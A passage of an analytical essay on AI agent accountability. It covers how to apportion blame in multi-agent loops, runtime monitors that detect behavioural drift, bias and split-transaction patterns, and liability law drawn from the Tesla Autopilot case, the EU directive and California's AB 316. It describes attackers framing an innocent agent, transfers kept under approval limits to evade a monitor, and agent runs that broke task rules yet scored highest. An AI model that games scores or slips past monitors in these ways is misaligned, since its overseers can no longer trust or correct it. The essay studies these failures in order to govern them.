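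The requirement that the shares add up to one is also open to question. Chockler and Halpern's grades don't have to add up to one, and two people who were each necessary for a harm can both be fully responsible for it. The paper considers requiring only part of the responsibility to be assigned, which raises the threshold, but this still treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided.

For companies that use agents, the model's most important omission is whoever set up the loop. The proof relies on outcomes that only members of the loop can affect. A manager who connected the agents, gave them access to the market and took no further part is not a member, and so bears no responsibility in the model. Yet the manager could have foreseen that unpredictable agents might lose money, and had full control over whether to connect them. The theorem identifies a real difficulty in dividing the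 effects of a feedback loop among its members, but it does not show that nobody can be held to account for creating the loop.

### From cause to responsibility

Who is to blame for a failure depends on the agents' duties as well as on its cause. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts of their incidents fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of the incidents. In their mathematics tests, 95% to 98% of the failures with a single inserted fault had two responsible agents under the standard they had chosen: the solver that made the mistake and the agent that combined the answers. The second agent was responsible only because it had a duty to combine the answers in a way that would have prevented the failure.

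An innocent party can be a cause of harm. In 600 simulated incidents, attackers with valid keys arranged for an agent that followed every rule to trigger the harm. In one method, the attacker issued a harmful command if the innocent agent sent a routine message, and otherwise behaved normally. The signed record and the reruns correctly showed that the message was a cause. Audita cleared the innocent agent only because someone had registered its duties beforehand and it had fulfilled them.

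Even when duties are well defined, some harm cannot be blamed on anyone from the record alone, because an agent can follow every rule, reason consistently and still get the wrong answer. Du and Chen prove that where such errors are possible, no standard based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

Two agents each receive a grade of ½ for R's statement, but neither can be held accountable. Hu and colleagues address this with a separate list that assigns each component to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it. The list would identify the company and the accounting firm as the parties behind the agents, but it would not settle what each owed the other. The firm seems careless by almost any standard for leaving out the filter. The company's faulty request is harder to judge. If the firm had promised to check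 that every request named only one customer, the company could argue that it was entitled to rely on that check. The promise would be in their contract, which neither agent had reason to open.

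## The argument that instability must be observable before it can be governed

The company and the accounting firm had one bad email to investigate, but some harms involve no such event. Suppose the company lets its email agent decide whether to grant refunds of up to €50. Two customers send the same complaint on the same day, and only one gets a refund. Over several months, the agent starts refusing refunds more often when customers write in poor English. No single refusal breaks a rule, and each log entry looks normal.

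Instability here means variation in an agent's behaviour across repeated runs, over time or in interaction with other systems, while its instructions stay the same. Several works from 2026 argue that nobody can govern instability without first being able to observe it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms come from variation or accumulation, and not from any single forbidden act.
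2. People can apply a rule only to what they can establish.
3. Ordinary logs record single events and do not record variation.
4. Rules that rely on such logs therefore leave these harms ungoverned.

### Who makes the argument

Ruddell (2026) argues in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* that "what cannot be observed cannot be governed." Ruddell is referring to errors that a model makes without any sign that software could detect in time.

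Marín and Chaudhary (2026) argue in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* that an agent can keep to its permissions and still become unsafe as its behaviour drifts. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a similar failure, in which an agent stays within its permissions but violates the expectations of the person it acts for.

Montes (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Evaluated for Structural Governability*, focuses more on how the parts of a system are connected. Montes imagines an agent that passes every test while all its important planning goes through a memory nobody can inspect, and the range of strategies it retrieves from that memory slowly narrows. The clearest support for the second premise comes from a legal paper, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), which holds that governance works only if it produces the knowledge needed to identify and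 reduce risk. Without that knowledge, governance may become mere formal compliance.

"Observable" means different things in these works. Ruddell needs measurements from inside the model while it generates text. Marín and Chaudhary need a long history of actions, and Montes needs a record of what the agent reads from and writes to its memory. A company could have any one of these records without the others.

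### An estimate of unobserved risk

Marín and Chaudhary give the fullest technical version. Before an agent carries out an action x, their system compares two quantities. S(x) is the evidence that the agent is behaving normally, and B̂(x) is an estimated upper limit on the risk that the action does not reveal by itself:

B̂(x) = U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x)

The system allows the action only if S(x) ≥ B̂(x) + ε, where ε is a safety margin.

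| Term | Risk | How the system estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| U(x), uncertainty | The agent's behaviour has drifted from normal | Compares recent outcomes and tool use with a reference |
| SB(x), structural bias | The controls block one group more than others | Tests the difference in blocking rates between that group and everyone else |
| RG(x), reality gap | Harmless steps add up to something harmful | Searches the sequence of actions for known patterns |

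To measure drift, the system uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. If q(k) is the normal share of outcome k and p(k) its recent share, then:

D = Σ p(k) log₂ (p(k) / q(k))

Suppose the email agent normally grants 70% of refund requests but has recently granted 50%. The divergence is about 0.126 bits, whereas it would be zero if the shares had not changed. The system raises an alarm when the divergence exceeds a threshold, which it sets by simulating how much the shares would vary by chance.

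Marín and Chaudhary derive three properties that such a system needs. It must monitor continuously, because one action is not enough to calculate drift or bias. It must anticipate violations, because detecting a fraudulent payment as it leaves is too late. Its automatic interventions may only tighten restrictions, so that an attacker cannot trick it into loosening them. They concede that their argument for this last property is the weakest, because the property blocks one known attack but does not limit how wrong the risk estimate can be. A system that has become too strict also needs a person to relax it.

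The word "unobserved" is a little misleading, since the system calculates every term from stored records. The risk is hidden only from someone who examines one action at a time. In practice, the system doesn't add up the terms, so the formula is better understood as a list of things to check. Drift and bias feed into an overall health index, while the search for patterns is a separate check that can block an action by itself.

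### Two calculations under assumed numbers

Marín and Chaudhary do not report measured detection rates or false alarms. They instead work through two invented attacks.

In one case, an attacker has an agent make five transfers of $4,800 to the same account within 30 minutes. Each is below the $5,000 limit that would require a second approval. The agent's overall use of tools barely changes. After four transfers, the divergence is 0.0018 bits, against a threshold of 0.085. The search for patterns blocks the fifth transfer.

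This illustrates the first premise well, but the system seems to react late. It defines the pattern as at least three transfers that are each below the limit and together reach it. The first three transfers already meet that definition, yet $19,200 leaves the account before the system blocks anything. The system also calculates a risk score, which may explain the delay, but the example gives the score only for the fifth transfer.

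The other calculation follows 500 loan applications, 12% of them from a minority group. The system blocks a steadily rising share of this group's applications, from 12% towards 38%, while the share it blocks for everyone else stays at 12%.

| Application | Event |
|---|---|
| 300 | The system tightens its settings because the gap has passed a target set in advance |
| About 408 | A standard statistical test would first find the gap significant |
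| About 481 | The gap would pass the permitted 25 percentage points |
| About 1,519 | The trend in the overall health index would reach the point of failure |

Marín and Chaudhary emphasise that the system acts 108 applications before the standard test would detect anything. But it acts earlier because of the target, not because its statistics are better. Only about 36 of the first 300 applicants are from the minority group, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the measured one about 15% of the time. Acting early may be sensible, but a company that does so will also act on many gaps that are due to chance.

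The last row shows a more serious weakness. The health index is an average, so good scores for drift and stability hide the bad score for fairness. Its forecast is about 1,000 applications too late. Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast conservative, but a warning that overestimates the remaining time is more dangerous than one that underestimates it. They acknowledge the problem and suggest a separate forecast for each measure.

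They also compare their design with eleven failures from an earlier study of agents under attack. They rate its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one. The low rating is for agents that influence one another, because the system monitors each agent separately.

### Errors without a warning

Ruddell looks for warnings within a single run. The study began with six small language models, three of which followed instructions well enough for the main test. In one task, the model had to double 8, subtract 4 and multiply the result by the number of steps taken so far. The intended answer is 36. Misleading instructions then told the models to count reading the problem as a step, which led to 48.

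While the models wrote, Ruddell monitored their hidden states, the internal numbers from which a model produces each token. Ruddell counted a sudden change in these states as a warning if it came before the model settled on the wrong answer.

| Model | Parameters | Warning before the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 57 tokens |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | None |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3 billion | None |

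Generating 57 tokens takes one to two seconds on an ordinary graphics card, which is long enough for software to stop a pending tool call. But the warning appeared reliably in Phi-3-mini only with randomness turned off. With randomness on, it appeared in 17 of 50 runs. Of the 48 runs in which the model locked into an answer, 31 had no earlier warning.

Ruddell also found that light additional training did not produce the signal in a Mistral model, and concludes that companies must choose a governable model from the start. The evidence for this is thin. The models are far smaller than those behind current commercial agents, and the comparison does not separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Ruddell has not published the formula for the signal and runs a company that sells such assessments.

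Another problem is that the task's instructions defined what counted as a step, so a model that answered 48 was arguably following them. The absence of internal conflict may therefore reflect obedience to misleading instructions, so the test is weaker evidence about mistakes that a model makes on its own.

Even a real silent error need not lead to a harmful action, because a checkpoint such as Aegis can still block the tool call. A second program could also redo the arithmetic without access to the model's hidden states. Ruddell recommends external checks of this kind for models that give no warning. The claim that instability must be observable before it can be governed is therefore too strong, because people can govern some errors by checking the output.

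### How much agents vary

There is much better evidence that agents behave differently from one run to the next. *AgentLens* ran the same coding agent five times on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall score barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100. A buyer who saw only that score would not know that the agent was inconsistent on half of the scenarios.

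In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of the tasks changed outcome between pass, partial success and failure over five runs.

More repeats give a clearer view of rare behaviour. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. Identical runs typically varied by 0.0107 on their measure of accuracy, more than the gap of 0.0095 between the highest and lowest of the six averages. When two combinations were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

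Ten of these 312 runs, or about one in 31, broke the task's rules on using data, and they included the seven highest-scoring runs. A team that repeats a task and keeps the best result could therefore easily select a run that broke the rules. At that rate, a test of three runs would include no such run nine times out of ten.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) identifies randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's plan as separate causes of instability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that different plans can also make an audit harder, even if the result is the same, because the agent takes its actions in a different order. Agents can also change by revising themselves. CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that clinical agents of this type can get worse without the decline showing in standard measures.

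Repeating a task under controlled conditions can also show what causes a pattern. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six models about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials, changing what the agent remembered about the user while keeping the search results fixed. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media increased citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points.

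Hagar's result is probably the best support for the first premise, since no rule forbids any one of those citations and the harm lies in the shift. Hagar could attribute the shift to the note because nothing else differed between the trials. One user's log would contain only runs with the note, so there would be no runs without it for comparison.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare error

Suppose the email agent makes a serious error once in 200 runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no error in n runs is 0.995ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

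0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6

The company therefore needs 598 runs. Smaller tests will often find nothing:

| Runs | Chance of seeing at least one error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 598 | 95% |

If all 598 runs are clean, the company can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below one in 200. This assumes that the tester recognises every error. If the tester notices only half, the company needs 1,197 runs.

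Detecting drift takes far more runs. Suppose an update raises the error rate from one in 200 to one in 100. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 4,700 runs from before the update and another 4,700 from after it.

These numbers are large but not prohibitive. If each run used as many tokens as the turn in OpenAI's tracing guide, 598 runs would use about 151 million tokens and take 16 hours if done one after another. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the instructions, and the test would cover only the kinds of request it included.

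Real use provides runs at no extra cost. At 1,000 emails a week, the company passes 598 runs within days and can expect about five serious errors a week, but its log does not mark them as errors. A customer who receives somebody else's data may complain, but one who is refused a refund usually doesn't know that another customer with the same complaint received one.

### The flash crash as a test

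On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Nugteren cites this "flash crash" as a precedent for harm from interacting agents. A single sell order set off reactions among many trading programs and temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no individual system malfunctioned. Any one program's log could therefore have looked normal, and the evidence of how the programs interacted was spread across many firms.

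The example supports the first premise, with some qualifications. The program behind the large order sold futures, which are contracts to trade at a later date, at a pace tied to market volume and without regard to price. When other programs traded the contracts among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster. It worked as designed, but somebody chose to use that design for a very large sale. Following Thompson's advice to describe failures narrowly would draw attention to that choice.

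At least one person also broke a rule that day, but US authorities took almost five years to publicly identify anyone. In 2015, they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same futures market by placing orders and cancelling them before they could trade. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year. How much Sarao's orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, approved rules in June 2010 that paused trading in individual shares after a sharp price movement, before it could attribute the crash. An exchange can apply such a rule using only the price, without knowing which programs are responsible or whether any has malfunctioned. The pauses limited this sort of instability years before regulators could trace orders across the market. This is strong evidence against the idea that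 governing instability requires a record of its causes.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Investigators needed a new record to find out who had placed which orders. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Exchanges and brokers must report the receipt of every order in US-listed shares and options, and any later routing, change, cancellation or trade. Each report includes a time and identifiers for the order, the broker and the customer. An investigator can then follow one order through several firms, which was impossible with the records in the email case.

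Building it took most of a decade. The SEC approved the plan in 2016, the exchanges missed their November 2017 deadline to start reporting, and they replaced the first contractor in 2019. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash. The operating budget for 2025 was close to $250 million.

In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take control of the Consolidated Audit Trail from 29 exchanges and associations and to pay for it with money from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would report substantially the same data, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027. The proposal would also rescind Rule 613, Newsroom America reports. Randall (2026) explains in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that lowering costs is one of its aims. SIFMA, a group representing securities firms, supports the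 change, according to its statement in Traders Magazine (*SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). Congressional funding would spare the industry the cost but make the record depend on yearly budget decisions.

The Consolidated Audit Trail makes it much easier to attribute an order to a customer and a broker, but it is less useful for explaining a crash. It covers equities and options (Doherty, 2026, *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail*). The large sell order of 2010 was in futures, so the trail would not have contained it. Rule 613 also does not require firms to report which program generated an order or what the program's settings were.

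The sequence of events can also be uncertain, because the plan allows brokers' clocks to be up to 50 milliseconds off the official time, and trading programs can react much faster than that. Even perfect timing would show only that one order followed another, not that the second was a response to the first.

A similar trail for AI agents would be harder to build because agents exchange free text and anyone can run one, whereas shares have standard identifiers and brokers need a licence. The EU AI Act imposes a much weaker duty in Article 72(2), which requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse, where relevant, how their systems interact with other AI systems. Nugteren observes that each provider does this from its own position and that the Act has no mechanism for sharing the findings.

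### Governing without observing

The first premise passes these tests, although a rule can treat a series of actions as one forbidden act. US law, for example, prohibits splitting cash transactions to avoid a reporting requirement. A company could similarly forbid its agent from sending more than $5,000 to one account in a day without approval, and a second $4,800 transfer that day would break the rule. Such rules work for harms that somebody foresaw, but nobody would have thought to write one about the user's distrust of mainstream media before an experiment like Hagar's.

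The second premise is too strong. The company can cap its agent's refunds at €500 a day, however erratic the individual decisions are. The software has to count the money, but nobody has to measure how the agent's behaviour varies. The company can also remove the refund tool. Strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of fault, doesn't require measuring that variation either.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, says the need for live failure detection depends on the stakes of an agent's actions, whether people can reverse them, and what tools the agent has. A company can therefore reduce the observation it needs by giving the agent less power, which is often cheaper than measuring the agent well.

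The €500 cap, however, controls how much money the agent can lose but not which customers it refuses. To find out whether a customer's poor English affects refunds, somebody has to compare many decisions. The argument for observation is strongest for this kind of unequal treatment.

The third premise is only partly right. A log of 10,000 refund decisions contains their variation, even though no single entry does. It may lack the model version, enough detail about each case to compare similar ones, or any information about the customer's group. The log may also be complete enough but go unread, as happened with the runs in which OpenAI eventually found the Medicare breach. The conclusion therefore needs qualifying. Rules that rely on logs leave these harms ungoverned if nobody has a duty to compare the entries.

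### Observation without the power to act

Governance also requires the ability to act on what is observed. For Montes, a system is governable only if people can see enough of what it is doing and redirect it before it does something irreversible. They must also be able to identify and revoke its permissions, and to intervene without destroying too much of its useful function. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly requires permission limits, approval steps and ways to revoke authority that the agent cannot bypass.

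People can also have the power to intervene and not use it, as when OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs before the Hugging Face breach but let the tests continue. Better observability might have made the danger clearer, but no one had decided who had to act on such signs and when.

Montes adds that how governable an agent is depends on who is trying to govern it. The company can read the agent's log, change the agent's instructions and switch it off. A customer can do none of this, so even with a published error rate, the customer can do little except go elsewhere.

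### From an error rate to one person's harm

A measured rate helps a regulator more than it helps a victim. Suppose an update to the email agent raises its rate of serious errors from one in 200 to one in 100, and R receives one of the bad emails. About half of the errors would have been expected without the update. As with the reruns of the accounting agent, the rates don't show whether the error in R's email was one of them. They also don't show whether the company, the model's provider or the accounting firm was at fault.

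A regulator may not need to resolve any individual case to find that the company released a worse version without testing it, or kept using the agent after the error rate had doubled. The error rate is good evidence for such a finding if the runs were comparable and the company recorded which version produced each one. A rule that sets a maximum error rate would therefore be easier to enforce than one that requires an explanation for every error.

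The company may still prefer not to know the rate. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that better governance can produce more detailed evidence for holding a company liable, which discourages companies from improving their governance. If the company runs 598 tests and finds three serious errors, it has created a document that R's lawyer could ask for. Unless a law requires the tests, the company can avoid this by not running them.

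## What courts do when the record is missing

A company that runs no tests has no results to hand over, but in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal car crash, Tesla had the crucial data and maintained that it did not. The case involved driver-assistance software, not an AI agent, but few other lawsuits have examined so closely what happens to an automated system's records after a death.

### The data from the crash

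On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He later said he was using Autopilot, which can steer and control speed but requires an attentive driver. While he looked for a dropped phone, the car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

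The car's computer packed its data on the crash into what Tesla calls a snapshot and sent it to the company. Tesla can turn a snapshot into a video of what the car detected and what it was about to do. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's system automatically confirmed that it had received the snapshot, and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

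Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla and began asking for the data in May 2023. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Tesla found camera footage and diagnostic logs but no snapshot. It had searched for two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. When it found neither, it concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

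In August 2024, five years after the crash, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. A hacker known as greentheonly examined a copy of the computers' contents for the plaintiffs and within minutes found data marked for deletion and proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

The two sides still disagree about why Tesla could not find the data. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, an Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) answers that the plaintiffs' own experts confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data.

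The video made from the snapshot shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the parked SUV. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in about 1.9 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. Tesla argued that a driver watching the road would have had time to react. The snapshot was good evidence of what the car detected, but the jury still had to decide what Tesla owed to people put at risk by an inattentive driver.

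### What the missing data cost Tesla

The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. Courts usually impose such severe sanctions only if a party acted wilfully or in bad faith, this harmed the other side, and a milder sanction would not be enough. Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, and ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it.

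In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla complains that three witnesses testified only about its handling of the data. Bloom ruled that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. Tesla also quotes one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. This is weak evidence, because an expert witness does not know what jurors discussed. Still, losing track of the snapshot quite possibly hurt Tesla more than handing it over in 2023 would have, since Tesla's own lawyer called its contents "amazingly helpful".

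Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page was last updated in July. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Several business groups also support the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the features the plaintiffs wanted were not standard in 2019, and that the punitive award exceeds legal limits. If Tesla wins on those grounds, the court may not address the missing data.

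### From a car to a software agent

Victims of a software agent would face a similar problem, because the company they are suing would often hold the best record. If the company said it had nothing more, they could not easily check. METR could estimate how many transcripts OpenAI had left out only because it could check them against a message board. The plaintiffs in Florida needed the car's computer.

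An agent running in a data centre leaves no such computer at the scene. The victim may have an email or a damaged account, but the only copies of the transcript could be on the defendants' servers. This safeguard may be disappearing even for cars. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access, and that extracting the data after a similar crash would now be impossible.

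A crash also causes data to be saved and makes a lawsuit likely. But when an agent emails R the wrong customer's payments, its software records that the email was sent successfully, and the log may be gone before anyone complains.

But some of the claims against Tesla didn't depend on the snapshot. The plaintiffs said the car should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention. Lawyers can show from a car's design that it lacks these features. Similarly, a customer could prove from an agent's settings that it could make payments without approval, even if no trace of the disputed payment survived.

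### Penalties for lost evidence

US federal courts distinguish between disobeying an order to produce evidence and losing the evidence. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* relied on the rule about disobedience. A separate rule, 37(e), covers lost electronic data, but only if a party should have kept the data because a lawsuit was under way or expected, and failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. eDiscovery Law's *Plaintiff’s “Lackadaisical attitude towards document preservation” Results in Prejudice to Defendant, Sanctions* (2016) quotes a court that called this limit a "genuine safe harbor" for parties that take such steps.

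If a party loses data that nobody can replace, and the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures to repair the harm. The court may tell jurors to assume the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

Courts sometimes respond to destroyed evidence with terminating sanctions, which end a case without a trial. AllRide, a self-driving startup accused of stealing a competitor's trade secrets, left automatic email deletion running during the lawsuit. It noticed in mid-June 2019 but did not tell the court or its opponent for two months. The judge called the destruction "staggering" and imposed terminating sanctions, according to Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020).

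Tesla's explanation that it could not find its records also failed in another Florida case. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that in October 2025 a state judge found Tesla had deliberately disregarded orders to produce evidence. According to Electrek, Tesla had claimed to find no incident reports of a certain type although it had thousands of pages of them, and its own witness said staff could find them by clicking on links. Bloom did not have such clear evidence of intent.

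These rules do little about records that never existed. A company that never logged its agent's actions has lost no records, so a US court has no grounds to penalise it under Rule 37(e). A company that routinely deletes its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum, before anyone threatens to sue, would probably also be safe under that rule. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof. In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim must prove carelessness and causation, so without evidence either way, the victim bears the loss.

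Courts can soften this burden, but their willingness varies with the type of claim. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded. In a negligence case, by contrast, a Florida appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors they could infer a motorcyclist's negligence unless the motorcyclist disproved it (Law360, *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash*).

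### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, changes this burden for defective products, including software and AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must normally still prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it.

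Article 9 helps the victim get evidence. Once a victim has presented enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has, while protecting trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
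- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after evidence is disclosed, the victim only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer that hides a log therefore risks having to prove that its agent was not defective. Taylor Wessing's *Product Liability Directive* notes that it is unclear whether courts will respond this way to minor disclosure failures or only when key information is missing. A manufacturer that never made a log has nothing to disclose, so the first presumption does not apply to it. But the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, extend the second presumption to products that lack logging required by law. Once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, a high-risk agent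 that cannot keep logs could count as defective for that reason. Neither presumption applies to an office agent with no legal duty to keep logs.

Courts may sometimes accept statistics in place of a trace. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* recounts the 2015 *Boston Scientific* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that a particular one was faulty. A victim might use an agent's measured error rate in the same way, although the ruling concerned devices on which patients' lives depend.

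The directive also excludes much of the harm that office agents do. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use for work. Financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. The directive would therefore not cover R's statement or an unfair refusal of a refund. If S is an individual, S would have a better claim over the disclosed payments under EU data protection law. S would have to prove a breach of that law, damage and a causal link, and the company would then escape liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible.

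The *EU AI Liability Directive*, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered more of these cases because it dealt with claims based on fault, including claims against companies that merely use AI. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each member state's rules on proof still govern these fault-based claims.

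### California bars one excuse

California has taken a narrower approach. Since 1 January 2026, its law AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law aims to ensure accountability when AI causes harm, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025).

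The law doesn't by itself make anyone liable, and the victim still has to prove the claim. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company can no longer defend itself by saying that its agent acted autonomously, but it can still blame a company whose agent acted earlier or later in the chain. In California, Matthias's lift manufacturer could not use the lift's autonomy as a defense, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the half-hour wait.

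### One frozen flat and three agents

Suppose that in 2027 a landlord's agent asks a maintenance firm's agent to turn off the heating in flat 12, which is empty. The maintenance agent passes the job to a heating company's agent. Each firm built its own agent. At some point, the flat number changes from 12 to 21. The pipes in flat 21 freeze and burst, and the tenant loses belongings worth €30,000.

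With full logs from all three firms, the error is easy to find. The landlord's agent wrote "12", the maintenance agent received "12" and sent "21", and the heating agent followed that instruction although its sensors showed that someone was living there. Signed delegation tokens could confirm which agent sent each instruction. A court would still have to decide whether the heating agent should have checked its sensors.

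In California, a jury might put 80% of the fault on the maintenance firm and 20% on the heating company. The tenant could still collect all of the economic losses from either company, because the state makes negligent defendants jointly liable for them. The two companies would then settle their shares between themselves. Under the EU directive, the tenant could claim from the maintenance firm as the maker of a defective agent, and perhaps from the heating company as well.

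Without logs, the tenant knows only that the heating went off. In a California negligence claim, each firm can say that another one changed the number, and the tenant cannot prove otherwise. The tenant might rely on *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a 1944 decision in which California's Supreme Court required a whole surgical team to explain an injury to an unconscious patient. But courts have rarely extended that decision, and three independent businesses have much less in common than the members of a surgical team.

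The EU directive may not help the tenant much either. Something clearly malfunctioned, but the tenant must connect a defect to a particular product. If the three agents are equally suspect, the chance that any one of them made the error is only one in three, and a court may not regard that as "likely".

A claim under the lease is simpler. If the landlord promised to provide heating, the tenant can sue for breach of that promise without knowing which agent made the mistake.

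| Basis of the claim | Who pays with full logs | Who pays with no logs |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence in California | The maintenance firm and the heating company, mostly the maintenance firm | Probably nobody, so the tenant bears the loss |
| EU product liability | The maintenance firm, perhaps with the heating company | Uncertain, because no single agent is clearly defective |
| The landlord's promise in the lease | The landlord, who can recover the money from the maintenance firm | The landlord, who probably cannot recover it |

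### Whether fault can be divided without a trace

Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in June 2026, argues that courts cannot apportion fault in such a chain without a record of what passed between the agents. Existing law assumes that a person chose the parts of a system or authorised a particular agent to act. When one agent selects others while it runs, there may be no person who chose that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part.

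Srinivasan wants laws to require a log at every handover, recording which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity. Legislators would then set a liability rule, such as making each developer liable for the whole loss, dividing the loss among developers in proportion to fault, or presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

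The frozen flat example supports much of this argument, since only the logs show that the maintenance agent changed the number. But if the law made every firm liable for the whole loss, or presumed that the developer of the landlord's agent was responsible, the tenant could recover damages even if no trace existed. Srinivasan's own options for dividing liability therefore weaken the claim that compensation requires a trace. A trace is still needed to work out which firm should ultimately bear the cost.

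The opposing view is that the deployer should be liable for harm its agent causes. Employers are already vicariously liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer was not careless. A similar rule for AI would let the tenant claim from the landlord. Unlike the tenant, the landlord chose the maintenance firm and can demand logs and a promise of repayment in the contract.

The Air Canada case came close to this result in 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, a customer, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which Air Canada's policy did not allow. A Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the answer, so the tribunal did not need to trace how the chatbot had produced it. Strictly speaking, the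 tribunal found Air Canada negligent, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

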